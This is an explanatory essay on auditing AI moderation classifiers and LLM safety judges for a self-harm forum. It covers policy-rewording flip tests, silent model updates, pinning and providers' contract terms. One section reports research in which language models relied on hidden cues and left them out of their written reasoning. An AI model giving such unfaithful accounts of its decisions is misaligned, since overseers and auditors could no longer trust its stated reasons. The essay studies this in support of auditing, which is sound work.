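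Their experiment with r/AskReddit, one of Reddit's largest communities, is more convincing because only the amount of rule text varied. The auditing model judged the same 37,286 decisions under three versions of the community's rules. With headings alone, it found that the rules could also support the opposite decision in 18.2% of cases. Short descriptions lowered this to 8.8%, and the full text with exceptions and worked examples lowered it to 7.4%.

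Anyone who audits a classifier should therefore read the text the classifier received. If the forum's volunteers judge a post with years of internal discussion in mind, they will find the rule clear and blame the classifier for failing to use context it was never given.

### The policy-invariance stress test

Human readers can establish what a policy means, but not whether the classifier's verdict depends on that meaning or on the phrasing. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) test this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* by changing the policy while keeping the case the same. The judges they tested read a written safety policy and a record of what an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) has done, then return "safe" or "unsafe". A policy-following classifier does much the same with a post, but the percentages below can't be applied to the forum because the study didn't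 test moderation of posts.

In the first part of the test, the policy gets a new wording with the same meaning. One kind of rewrite changes the sentence structure, another replaces words with equivalents ("must not" becomes "is prohibited from"), and a third moves the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree unanimously that a rewrite preserved six features of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and its burden of proof. A verdict that changes anyway is a flip. Because models also flip when nothing has changed, Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times and subtracted that background rate:

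excess flip rate = share of verdicts that flip after the rewrite − share that flip on identical reruns

GPT-5.4-mini flipped on roughly 7 to 9% of cases after each kind of equivalent rewrite, but it also flipped on 6.8% of identical reruns. Subtracting that baseline leaves an excess of 1.1%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

A judge that ignored the policy would pass this part perfectly, so the second part replaces a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". Verdicts should now change, nearly always from unsafe to safe.

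The third part separates clear cases from ambiguous ones. One benchmark had human labels under both a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues treated a case as ambiguous if the two labels differed. An equivalent rewrite doesn't justify a flip on a clear case, and they call such a flip unreasonable.

| Judge | Flips on identical reruns | Excess flips, equivalent rewrites | Flips, strict to lenient | Unreasonable share of all flips |
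|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% | 31% |

The excess figures in the table pool all three kinds of equivalent rewrite. Moving the exceptions produced the largest excess for three of the five judges, including DeepSeek-V3.2, whose 9.1% is the figure Weng and colleagues give in their summary. Gemini 3 Flash reached 10.4% when only the sentence structure changed, but it also returned many malformed answers. The effect of moving exceptions is a problem for the forum, because its policy consists largely of exceptions that let members talk about urges, relapses and recovery.

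Between 32% and 71% of verdicts flipped when the policy became more lenient, and all but one of those 516 flips went in the expected direction, so the judges do respond to the policy's content. In Weng and colleagues' own figures, every judge reacted several times more strongly to this change than to meaningless ones, which contradicts their conclusion that judges respond to both with "comparable strength". They have better support for their claim that someone who sees a single verdict flip after an edit can't tell from the flip alone whether the edit changed the rule.

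The last column gives a share of the flips, not of all verdicts, and it still includes the background rate. Three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent and about half of the sampled cases were clear, so flips scattered at random would put about 30% in this column. Most of the judges are close to that, which suggests that their flips are hardly more common on difficult cases than on easy ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one large model tested, has no excess flips, so its 31% may only be the variation that any rerun would show. Weng and colleagues treat the range of 18 to 43% as an upper bound, because moving an exception may change which duty stands out. Without the rewrites that move an exception, the range is 15.1 to 34.4%.

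The researchers propose that anyone who publishes results from such a judge should attach a Judge Card, a short standard report that lists the three measurements and the conditions behind them: the answer format, the number of reruns, the model version and the date. The card also gives a score, which is 1 minus five times a weighted sum, with a minimum of zero. The sum is 0.4 times the excess flip rate, plus 0.3 times the share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction, plus 0.3 times the unreasonable share. GPT-5.4-mini gets 0.70 and GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.54, although GPT-5.6 Sol had fewer excess flips. GPT-5.6 Sol's whole deduction comes from its unreasonable share, the doubtful 31%. The weights reflect the researchers' priorities, so a deployer would learn more from the separate measurements than from the score.

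A card is also valid only for the policy used in the test. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess flip rate to the largest. A provider could publish cards for the template policies it offers, but somebody would have to run the test again for the forum's own 500-word policy.

### When the same flip has two explanations

When they prepared CoPE's training policies, Chakrabarti and colleagues also compared verdicts under two wordings, a procedure they call binocular labelling. They took a changed verdict as a sign that the policy needed work, whereas Weng and colleagues count it as a fault in the model.

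The difference comes from what each team had already established. Weng and colleagues had people confirm that the two wordings meant the same. The CoPE team had only a language model's rewording, lightly corrected by hand, so a mismatch could mean that the original was vague, that the rewrite had altered the rule or that the labelling model was unsteady. To help tell these apart, people read each mismatched post and decided which label was more faithful to the original policy. If they could decide easily, the text was probably clear and the model had misread it, but if they couldn't, the text needed revision.

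The forum could do the same with one day's posts and read only the mismatches. Suppose each wording flags 189 posts. At an F1 of 0.9, the level at which the CoPE team accepted a policy, the two sets would share about 170 posts, and the verdict on about 38 others would depend on the wording. Someone could read those 38 in an evening, but they also show how arbitrary a policy can be even after passing a demanding test.

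A third explanation is that the reader misunderstood the task, however well the policy is written. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls this an operational failure and separates it from policy ambiguity. In the study, 123 people had each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The researchers fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's ratings and compared these with rules fitted to experts' ratings.

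Some annotators rated a conversation unsafe whenever the user had behaved harmfully, even if the chatbot's reply was safe. They judged the whole exchange, although the task was to judge only the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing outright, because the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject was good enough. Clearer task instructions would fix the first problem, and a more precise policy would fix the second.

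A classifier can fail in the same way. If the forum sends it a whole thread, it may flag a kind reply because the message above encourages self-harm. The error came from translating the policy into a prompt that didn't mark which post to judge. The definition of harm is fine, and the model may have interpreted it correctly.

Oesterling and colleagues add another category, value pluralism, for people who understand the policy but disagree about what is harmful. They admit that the line between value pluralism and ambiguity is blurred, since clarifying a vague rule often means choosing one group's values over another's. If the forum's volunteers split over whether a remark encourages self-harm, they may need to settle a disagreement about recovery before they can write a clearer rule.

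### An audit of 200 contested decisions

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the forum audits 200 decisions that members disputed and the volunteers now think were wrong. The auditor first reruns each post with the same prompt and model, and the verdict changes on 10. For the other 190, a panel reads the exact text that the classifier received, without seeing its verdict. On 70 posts, the panel splits over what the text requires. On 60, the panel and the classifier agree about the text, but the forum doesn't want the result, as with the post about throwing away razor blades. On the remaining 60, the panel unanimously reaches a different verdict from the classifier's.

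So far, the audit has attributed 130 policy errors to the forum and 60 interpretation errors to the provider, with 10 errors unexplained. But the auditor then rewords the policy, checks with the panel that the meaning is unchanged, and reruns the classifier on the 60 posts with interpretation errors. The classifier now gets 25 of them right.

| Finding | Decisions | Could the forum have prevented it? | Could the provider have prevented it? |
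|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict not reproducible | 10 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Panel splits over the text | 70 | Yes, with clearer wording | No |
| Text clear, result unwanted | 60 | Yes, with a different rule | No |
| Classifier misreads, rewording cures it | 25 | Yes, with the other wording | Yes, with a steadier model |
| Classifier misreads, rewording fails | 35 | Not with this rewording | Yes, with a better model |

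The forum could have prevented 155 of the errors and the provider 60. These add up to 215, more than the 200 decisions in the audit, because either party could have prevented 25 of the errors. Another 10 remain unexplained. For the 25 shared errors, the forum can truthfully say that a sound classifier would have understood its policy, and the provider can truthfully say that another wording would have worked. Splitting the 25 evenly would give totals of 142.5 and 47.5, but nothing in the audit supports an even split over any other.

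The two parties' shares can also add up to less than the total number of errors. Perhaps some of the 35 stubborn errors would disappear only if the forum rewrote an exception and the provider also trained the model to give exceptions more weight. Neither party could have prevented such an error alone, so counting only the errors each could have prevented alone would leave it out of both shares.

The table's entries depend on several assumptions. If the forum had pasted in a provider's template, the provider, too, could have prevented many of the 130 policy errors. A provider might also have built the classifier to send unclear posts to a person. And the forum might have avoided some misreadings with a higher threshold, though more harmful posts would have got through.

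The auditor should repeat the runs on the 25, since a verdict can change by chance, and should check that the new wording doesn't cause errors on posts the classifier used to get right. The forum could have used the other wording, but it had no way of knowing that the wording mattered. If the provider had measured how much the placement of exceptions affected its model's verdicts and hadn't told its customers, it would have a weak case for blaming the forum's drafting.

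The panel can mislead as well. If 30% of competent readers would understand a sentence differently from the rest, a panel of three would still be unanimous 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and the auditor would record the text as clear. With seven readers, this falls to about 8%. If the readers are all volunteers from the forum, they may also unanimously apply a norm that nobody wrote down, as Reddit's moderators sometimes did, and the auditor would then blame the provider for a policy error.

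Disputed decisions also overrepresent wrongful blocking, because missed harm rarely leads to an appeal. Only 10 of the 9,811 posts that the forum lets through each day break the policy, so an auditor sampling these posts at random would read nearly a thousand, on average, to find one missed harm.

### The model's stated reasons

The auditor can't replace this work by reading the classifier's reasoning to see where it went wrong, because a model can write a plausible justification that had little to do with its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which language models relied on hidden cues to reach an answer and then left the cues out of their explanations.

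How often this happens is uncertain, partly because researchers measure it differently. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a cue had influenced a model's answer. The written reasoning was faithful in 82.6% of cases by the most lenient method and 69.7% by the strictest. These weren't moderation decisions, but an auditor who trusted every explanation would have been wrong in about 17% to 30% of cases, depending on the method.

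OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning, according to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). That removes one cause of reasoning that merely looks good, but the reasoning may still be inaccurate, and OpenAI warns that it may misstate the policy. If the reasoning cites a rule that the forum never wrote, the model may have misread the policy, or it may have reached its verdict in some other way and invented the rule while explaining it.

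The reverse case is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. The explanation may merely repeat the policy's vocabulary, as in Chance and Chang's tests with reclaimed slurs. A provider could cite such an explanation as proof that its model followed the forum's policy, and the forum could cite the same text to blame the policy's template.

A high confidence value doesn't help much either. O'Herlihy and Català report that confidence in the final label stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 whether or not the model and the human moderators agreed.

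The reasoning can still suggest what to test. Suppose the classifier's stated reason for blocking a post is that the sentence "it was the only thing that calmed me" encourages self-harm. The auditor can delete the sentence and run the post again several times. If the classifier still blocks the post, that sentence can't have been the whole reason. Oesterling and colleagues tested their fitted rules similarly. They edited out the features that were decisive under a rule and checked whether the output of the model that had produced the labels changed, which it did in a majority of cases. Because they derived the rules from labels alone, an auditor could apply the method to a classifier that gives no reasons.

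### Who holds the evidence

The audit requires the post as the classifier received it, the full prompt, the model version and its settings, the score, the threshold and the action. The forum has most of this when the decision is made and can easily save it, but it has to do so before anyone complains. Palla and colleagues recommend a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to a prompt and the reason for it. They concede that documenting every small edit is a burden, but also that small edits can shift verdicts. A self-harm forum has a further problem, because its log of posts would contain some of the most sensitive things its members have written.

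If the forum hosts the model itself, it can save the model too. If the provider hosts it, the provider knows exactly which version ran and what instructions its software added around the forum's policy. An auditor who lacks those instructions may mistake an error in them for an error in the policy.

Much of the testing needs only permission to send queries. Weng and colleagues used eight calls to the judge per case (three identical runs and five rewrites), so the same test on 200 forum posts would take 1,600 calls. The human reading takes longer to arrange, because five readers who spend two minutes on each of 200 posts need more than 33 hours between them, and certifying the rewrites takes additional time. A provider with hundreds of customers could staff this more easily than a group of volunteers, but it would be investigating its own product. It would also have an interest in the panel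 finding posts unclear, since it doesn't have to answer for those, while the forum would have an interest in the panel finding them clear.

An outside auditor would avoid both conflicts but would need the forum's logs and the provider's cooperation. If the model is hosted, the provider may be the only party able to confirm that the auditor is querying the same model that blocked the post. Without that confirmation, the auditor can't tell whether the 10 verdicts that failed to reappear changed because of random variation or because the model had been replaced.

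## When the classifier is updated and the policy is not

If the provider replaced the model before the audit, the forum has enforced two definitions of harm without anyone editing the policy. A silent update is a change to the classifier that alters verdicts under an unchanged policy and is made without specific notice to the deployer.

Suppose the forum blocks any post that scores above 0.8. The old model gave a recovery story 0.76 and the new one gives it 0.83, so a story that members could have read in March gets blocked in April. Bluesky runs the same risk, because its software turns Hive's scores into labels at fixed values, such as 0.96 for self-harm.

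A new model may also apply the same policy differently. The old one may have applied "encourage" only to posts that urge somebody to act, while the new one also applies it to posts that express approval, and would flag the post from the member who wrote that cutting calmed her down. With a fixed-taxonomy classifier, the provider can add or redefine a category, and a deployer that blocks whatever the service flags then enforces a rule it did not write.

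The provider can also change the system around a model without changing the model itself. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls this version drift and distinguishes it from product drift, where the same name comes to refer to a different model or to none. For instance, Anthropic returned its Fable 5 model to service in July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. According to Facchini's summary of OpenAI's documentation, OpenAI may make infrastructure changes a few times a year that can alter the output of an unchanged model.

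### "Latest" and dated names at OpenAI

All the examples in *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its hosted service, call "omni-moderation-latest", an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer model at any time. A pinned version stays fixed until the deployer changes it. OpenAI also uses a dated name, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", for the model it released on that day.

OpenAI warns in the guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that custom policies relying on the scores "may need recalibration over time". Recalibrating means working out the thresholds again, normally with labelled posts. The warning has no date, so a deployer that took it seriously would have to keep checking indefinitely. In the guide's sample response, the "model" field contains only the alias. If the forum saved a response like that, it would have no record of which model had scored the post.

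In September 2024, OpenAI replaced an older text-only model, as it announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). Several things changed at once:

- The new model accepted images in six categories covering violence, self-harm and sexual content.
- It had two new categories, for advice on wrongdoing and for advice on violent wrongdoing. A deployer that moved to it and blocked everything it flagged would have begun removing shoplifting tips.
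- It performed better in 98% of the 40 languages OpenAI tested. The biggest gain was in Telugu, where the result was 6.4 times the old one, so a Telugu-speaking community would probably have noticed a sudden change in enforcement.
- OpenAI calibrated the scores so that they better matched the probability of a violation.

Calibration makes scores easier to interpret, but it also changes what an existing threshold does. Suppose 60% of the posts that scored 0.8 on the old model were violations, and 80% of those that score 0.8 on the new one are. A deployer that keeps its threshold at 0.8 is then applying a different standard. The match between scores and violation rates also depends on the mix of posts, so a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% chance of a violation on a forum where only 1% of posts break the rules. OpenAI promised that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future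 moderation models", but deployers can't check this until it releases the next one.

In June 2026, OpenAI published the information sheet that gives the dated model's accuracy scores for self-harm. The sheet also defines the categories and describes the training data in general terms, but its accuracy scores cover only text, not images. It gives no error rates at particular thresholds, so the forum couldn't use it to predict its 99 wrongful blocks a day. The sheet also doesn't list changes since release or commit OpenAI to warning deployers before the next replacement. It presents the 2024 model as the one behind the service, which suggests that the alias had pointed to the same model for 20 months.

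Repeated testing also suggests the service has been fairly stable. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, sent it 3,121 Wikipedia texts every week from July to September 2025. They report that its behaviour stayed constant between public updates. Even so, 92 texts received different verdicts in different weeks, which is more than the roughly 75 texts (about 2.4%) that the service flagged in an average week. These 92 may be borderline texts, but a deployer that watched only the total number flagged would have missed the changes.

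### Perspective API

Perspective API is the best-documented case of a moderation service that changed while its users treated its scores as fixed. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017. It scores how "toxic" a comment is, meaning how likely the comment's rudeness is to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that Jigsaw retrained the model without offering pinned versions or publishing a changelog.

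Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old text. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web that its creators had scored with Perspective before September 2020. The creators had taken 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and split each into an opening, called the prompt, and a continuation. Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same text to Perspective in February 2023, so any systematic difference had to come from the service.

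At a threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although Pozzobon and colleagues put it at 49%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,200 still did. A platform that blocked posts at 0.75 would therefore have blocked about a fifth as many of these sentences under the same written rule. If it published statistics, it could have reported a fall in toxicity that was entirely due to the update.

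Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores for some heavily profane sentences rose from about 0.1 to above 0.7. The newer model was probably better on these examples, but anyone who compared its scores with the old ones would still have been misled.

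HELM, a public benchmark of language models, compared toxicity scores for 37 models that its maintainers had added at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, 13 models had different results on the main measure, and the ranking changed in 24 places. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, although the benchmark was only about six months old. They also rescored the output of UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic that its developers had published a few months earlier. The average worst-case toxicity of the same text fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement that explained the difference. Jigsaw had an announcement list, but it had told users that it couldn't notify them of every model update.

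Jigsaw will shut Perspective down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting new requests for access after February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues advise researchers to save their scores before the shutdown, along with the query date, the threshold and any version information. They have released scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed baseline for comparing replacements. The release doesn't include the texts, so users have to get those from the original datasets.

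A platform also has to redo the decisions that depend on the scores. Discourse, which makes forum software, has a plugin that sends posts to Perspective. The plugin's documentation suggests warning authors at a score of about 0.85 and alerting moderators at about 0.9. Replies on its support page direct users to general-purpose language models that each community can instruct. A forum that takes this advice has to write its own definition of harm instead of relying on Jigsaw's. The 0.9 threshold won't carry over to the new model either, because Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores against an even mix of toxic and non-toxic text.

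### Other models and other providers

General-purpose models have changed in similar ways. *Watch Your Language* (2023) compared two releases of GPT-3.5 on rule-based moderation, using the same prompts and comments. Between March and June 2023, median recall fell from 0.63 to 0.40 and precision rose from 0.75 to 0.83. *SLM-Mod* (2024) reports a smaller change of the same kind between two releases of GPT-4o. Recall fell from 55.7% to 44.7% and precision rose from 73.6% to 76.3%. The newer release missed 2,166 comments that the older one had caught. In both cases, a platform that switched would have wrongly flagged fewer posts and missed more harm.

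These models are old, and the more recent evidence comes mostly from tasks other than moderation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared how often judgments changed between two runs of the same version and how often they changed between an old version and a new one. The rate was 12 to 35 percentage points higher when the version changed, depending on the model family. Of the five version changes in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), some made essay scoring harsher and the rest made it more lenient. A deployer therefore can't prepare for an update by moving its threshold slightly in advance.

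*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) is the closest parallel to an unchanged policy, though it covers only about two dozen papers submitted for peer review. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus rated the papers under instructions to accept roughly the top 30%. The older version accepted 92% and the newer one 12%. Changes to the instructions and software moved each version's acceptance rate by at most 25 points, while the gap between versions was always at least 43 points. If moderation works similarly, the provider's next release could affect the forum's verdicts more than weeks of policy changes by its volunteers.

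Deployers often can't tell which version of a classifier they are using. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared what five commercial moderation services disclosed. Google named the model behind its service, while Amazon and Microsoft gave neither a model version nor a date. Amazon did list an interface version from 2017, but this identifies the format of requests and responses, which can stay the same when the model changes. The providers may have improved their documentation since then.

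### The forum's provider releases a better model

Suppose the forum's provider updates the name "latest" to point to a new model. At the forum's existing threshold, recall rises from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. The forum still receives 10,000 posts a day, 100 of which break the policy.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harms per day | 10 | 5 |
| Wrongful blocks per day | 99 | 198 |
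| All blocked posts per day | 189 | 293 |
| Precision on the forum's posts | 48% | 32% |
| F1 on the forum's posts | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| F1 on an even mix of harmful and harmless posts | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The provider can honestly call the new model an improvement, because it misses half as much harm and has a higher F1 when tested on an even mix of violating and non-violating posts. On the forum's own posts, where violations are rare, its F1 is lower than the old model's.

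Whether the forum is better off depends on how it weighs the two kinds of error. If recall rises by Δr and the false-positive rate by Δf, and p is the share of posts that violate, each additional harm caught costs this many additional wrongful blocks:

Δf(1 − p) / (Δr × p)

For the forum, this is (0.01 × 0.99) / (0.05 × 0.01), or about 20 wrongful blocks for each additional harm caught. On a service where half of all posts break the rules, the same update would wrongly block one post for every five additional harms caught. The volunteers might well accept 20 blocked posts to stop one that encourages a member to hurt himself. They might also decide that a forum can't support its members if it blocks 198 harmless posts a day. Either choice is defensible, but the provider made it for them, perhaps without knowing it.

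The forum may be able to recover the old balance by raising its threshold. If the new model is better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, a higher threshold could bring the false-positive rate back to 1% and still catch more than 90% of violations. To make this change, the volunteers need to know that the model has changed, and they need labelled posts to find the new threshold. If they had configured the classifier to return only 0 or 1, they would have no threshold to raise.

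They might notice this update without being told, because the number of posts blocked each day jumps from 189 to 293. But an update that replaced one set of mistakes with another of the same size would leave the daily total unchanged.

### Pinning and notice

Pinning the model would have kept this update from reaching the forum until the volunteers had tested it. During testing, however, the forum would have continued to miss 5 more harms a day than it would with the update. Pinning also only postpones the work, since providers eventually retire old versions.

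A pinned name also doesn't guarantee that everything behind it will stay the same. Facchini examined the public documents of five model providers and one hosting company in October 2026 and found that four offered pinned names. Only Anthropic promised without restrictions that the model itself would stay the same, and its promise didn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. A version number in a name doesn't pin the model, either. On 8 October, Google's changelog recorded that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash.

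Facchini's own experiment gives some reason to doubt that a model's behaviour stays the same even under a dated name. He had models decide how much to invest in the same start-up while he varied the founder's name and university. GPT-4.1, called by the same dated name a year later, still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four fifths of its earlier size, and the overall pattern of preferences differed significantly. He can't say why, because he did not record which model had answered in the first set of responses. He also ran only one repeat for each model at the later date, which is too few to measure normal variation between runs.

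Notice periods give deployers time to test a replacement. For generally available models, OpenAI and Mistral state a minimum of six months and Anthropic 60 days, while Google states none for its stable versions. In the two cases where Facchini could compare stated and actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case. These periods apply when general-purpose models are retired, so they may not cover moderation services, and they don't cover changes to the serving system. Whether a customer can enforce any of them depends on the contract.

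Facchini also proposes that every response identify the model that produced it. This wouldn't prevent an update, but the forum's auditor could at least tell whether the same model had answered both times, and adding the identifier would probably take the provider very little work.

### Testing for changes

The forum can look for changes without the provider's help. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set, a fixed collection of texts that is rescored at intervals. The volunteers could save 2,000 randomly chosen posts with their verdicts and resubmit them every week. They wouldn't need to label the posts in advance, because they would read only those whose verdicts had changed. They should run the set twice on the first day to learn how many verdicts change by chance.

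After the update in the example, at least 20 or so posts in the set would have new verdicts, and at two minutes each the volunteers could read them in about 40 minutes. But a random set would contain only about 20 violations, so halving the missed harm would change the verdict on only one post. To monitor missed harm, the volunteers would need to add perhaps 200 known violations. If they took these only from posts the classifier had already blocked, the old model would have caught every one, so they could detect that a new model was worse but not that it was better. Storing such a set also raises the same privacy problem as storing the forum's logs.

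Before it accepts a new version, the forum should also check how the scores are distributed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes a compatibility test on a fixed set of items, which first checks whether the scores have collapsed. One new version in the study gave 93% of items the same score, so no threshold could separate those items. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends testing model changes and prompt changes separately before combining them, so the volunteers shouldn't rewrite their policy on the day they change models.

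Parallel running is more thorough. The forum would send every live post to both versions of the classifier, act on the old version's result and compare the results. In the example, the versions would disagree on at least 104 posts a day, and on as many as 312 if their mistakes never overlapped. Reading all of these would take between three and a half and ten and a half hours a day, so the volunteers could read only a sample. The forum would also have to pay for both versions, and could run them in parallel only while the provider kept the old one available.

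Open weights remove the provider from the process, so both *SLM-Mod* and Hartmann and colleagues favour them. But the forum would have to run the model itself, and changes to the serving software could still affect results. If the model went out of date, the volunteers could not claim that the provider should have updated it. Hartmann and colleagues add that deployers version their prompts no more carefully than providers versioned their models, so a forum could pin the model and still lose track of its own policy.

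### Why providers don't want to wait

If a provider has just taught its model to recognise coded emoji for a method of self-harm, giving deployers notice before the update lets posts that use the code through for longer. People using the code would also learn from a detailed announcement that they need a new one. Hartmann and colleagues, who criticise Jigsaw for retraining Perspective silently, accept that new slurs and coded language justified retraining it. The provider also has to pay to keep old versions running, and each deployer that stays on one remains exposed to a trick the provider knows how to stop.

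If the forum kept the old model for six months, it would miss about 900 harmful posts that the new one would have caught, but it would also avoid about 18,000 wrongful blocks. The provider's argument is therefore strongest for an update that closes a specific gap and much weaker for one that makes the model stricter about everything.

Updating a classifier too quickly is also risky. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, mentions the risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that adapts to new threats loses some of what it learned before. A provider that rushes out a fix for the emoji could make its model worse at recognising ordinary encouragement of self-harm, and would find out only by testing the model on older examples.

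Urgency can justify updating the classifier before the forum has had time to test it, but it doesn't justify failing to tell the forum afterwards. The provider can tell its customers the same day that the model and its error rates have changed, and by how much, without describing the evasion. It can also keep the old version available for a few weeks. The forum would have a weak complaint about the 99 additional wrongful blocks if it received such a notice and never looked at its threshold again. But if it had received only a general warning that scores may need recalibration, it could reasonably object that the warning didn't say when.

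## What providers' terms of use assign to deployers

The forum's contract with the provider determines whether the forum can do more than complain about an unannounced update. The volunteers have probably never read the contract. A customer accepts OpenAI's services agreement by clicking "I agree" or by using the service.

The May 2025 edition of that agreement covers OpenAI's hosted moderation service, among other things. OpenAI has since issued an edition effective from 1 January 2026. Extracts from it collected by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, have the same wording as the May edition on excluded damages and the customer's right to leave. Hive's *Terms of Use* (2025), last revised on 14 November, apply to customers who have no separate agreement with Hive. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

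| | OpenAI, hosted (May 2025) | Hive (November 2025) | gpt-oss-safeguard (Apache 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | Service matches its documentation in all material respects | None | None |
| Who must check the output | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Most the provider pays | Deployer's fees for the past 12 months, with exceptions | $100 in total | Nothing, unless the law requires it or the provider agrees to it |
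| Provider covers claims against the deployer | Only over intellectual property | No | No |
| Deployer covers claims against the provider | Yes, over its application, its content or a breach | Yes, over any use of the service | Not for ordinary use |
| Notice of changes | By email, if an update materially reduces functionality | None promised | A downloaded model doesn't change |
| Records | Yearly report on security audits, on request | No responsibility for storing data | Deployer keeps its own |
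| Publicity | No public statements about the relationship without permission | No disclosure of output without permission | No restriction |

Microsoft sets similar terms for the ready-made classifiers in Purview, its software for managing an organisation's data. Customers remain responsible for every decision to block or remove content, shouldn't use the classifiers as their only means of detection, and must accept updates at Microsoft's discretion. Zentropi's terms depend on the model. According to ROOST, Zentropi's newer text classifier is open source; *CoPE-B-A4B-MM*, a version that also handles images and video, requires a commercial licence, and applicants must describe their intended use.

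### Warranties and the duty to check

A warranty is a promise about the service that the customer can enforce. Hive gives no warranty of accuracy and advises customers "to refrain from relying on Hive Services", although platforms buy automated moderation in order to rely on it. Apart from its promise about the documentation, OpenAI supplies its services "as is", meaning that the customer accepts any faults.

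Suppose the forum uses OpenAI's hosted moderation service. The documented self-harm category includes depictions, so if the service flags the recovery story, it is arguably doing what OpenAI promised, even though the forum's rules allow the story. The missed post gives the forum a better basis for complaint, because it encourages self-harm, which the category clearly covers. But OpenAI describes the scores as the model's confidence and publishes accuracy figures well short of perfect, so a single miss is hardly a material departure from the documentation. The forum would have a stronger claim if the service stopped returning self-harm scores.

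Under OpenAI's agreement, the customer is also "solely responsible" for all use of the output and for evaluating whether it is accurate and appropriate. The volunteers are the right people to do part of this evaluation, because only they can measure how the classifier performs on their own posts. However, they can't find out how much the verdicts would vary if OpenAI retrained the model, and the clause makes no exception for faults the customer can't find.

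Hive's customers must also get its written consent before sending it personal data, and they must mark such data when they submit it. A member's account of her self-harm, posted under a name that identifies her, is personal data, so the volunteers could break the contract by submitting even one such post unmarked or without consent.

### Who pays if a member is injured

A liability cap is the most that one party must pay the other for a loss. OpenAI's cap is whatever the customer paid it in the previous twelve months. The moderation service is free, so if a forum buys nothing else from OpenAI, the cap is zero. If the forum spent $40 a month on another OpenAI service, the cap would be $480. The cap does not apply to gross negligence (very serious carelessness) or wilful misconduct, but an ordinary misclassification is unlikely to be either. OpenAI also excludes most indirect losses, such as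 lost profits, so the forum probably couldn't claim for donations it lost when members left.

Hive's $100 liability cap covers all of a customer's claims together and doesn't rise with spending. A platform that paid Hive $100,000 a year could recover at most a thousandth of one year's fees. Customers also release Hive from every past, present and future claim, including claims for personal injury and death. If a court enforced that release in full, customers couldn't recover even the $100.

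The injured member has not agreed to these terms. A contract generally binds only the people who make it, and an outsider can enforce it only in limited cases, such as when the parties meant to give that outsider rights. Hive disclaims liability to "any third party", but it can't remove a claim that the law gives to someone who never accepted its terms. The person who wrote the recovery story can't rely on OpenAI's warranty either, because OpenAI made it to the forum.

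The contract can still decide who pays in the end through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's costs when an outsider brings a claim. OpenAI indemnifies customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, and its *Service terms* (2026) extend this protection to the output. This protection doesn't help with either post. In return, customers indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to their applications or content. OpenAI (2023) defined customer content in its older business terms as the input and output together. If that definition still holds, a wrong score counts as the forum's content.

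Suppose the member who read the encouraging post wins $50,000, if the law allows such a claim at all. If he wins against the forum, the forum can recover at most $100 from Hive, or nothing from OpenAI if the forum used only the free service. If he wins against the provider, the provider can ask the forum for the whole $50,000 plus legal costs. OpenAI's liability cap generally applies to both parties, but it doesn't limit what either owes under an indemnity. Either way, the forum bears nearly all of the loss, even if its policy was clear and the classifier misapplied it.

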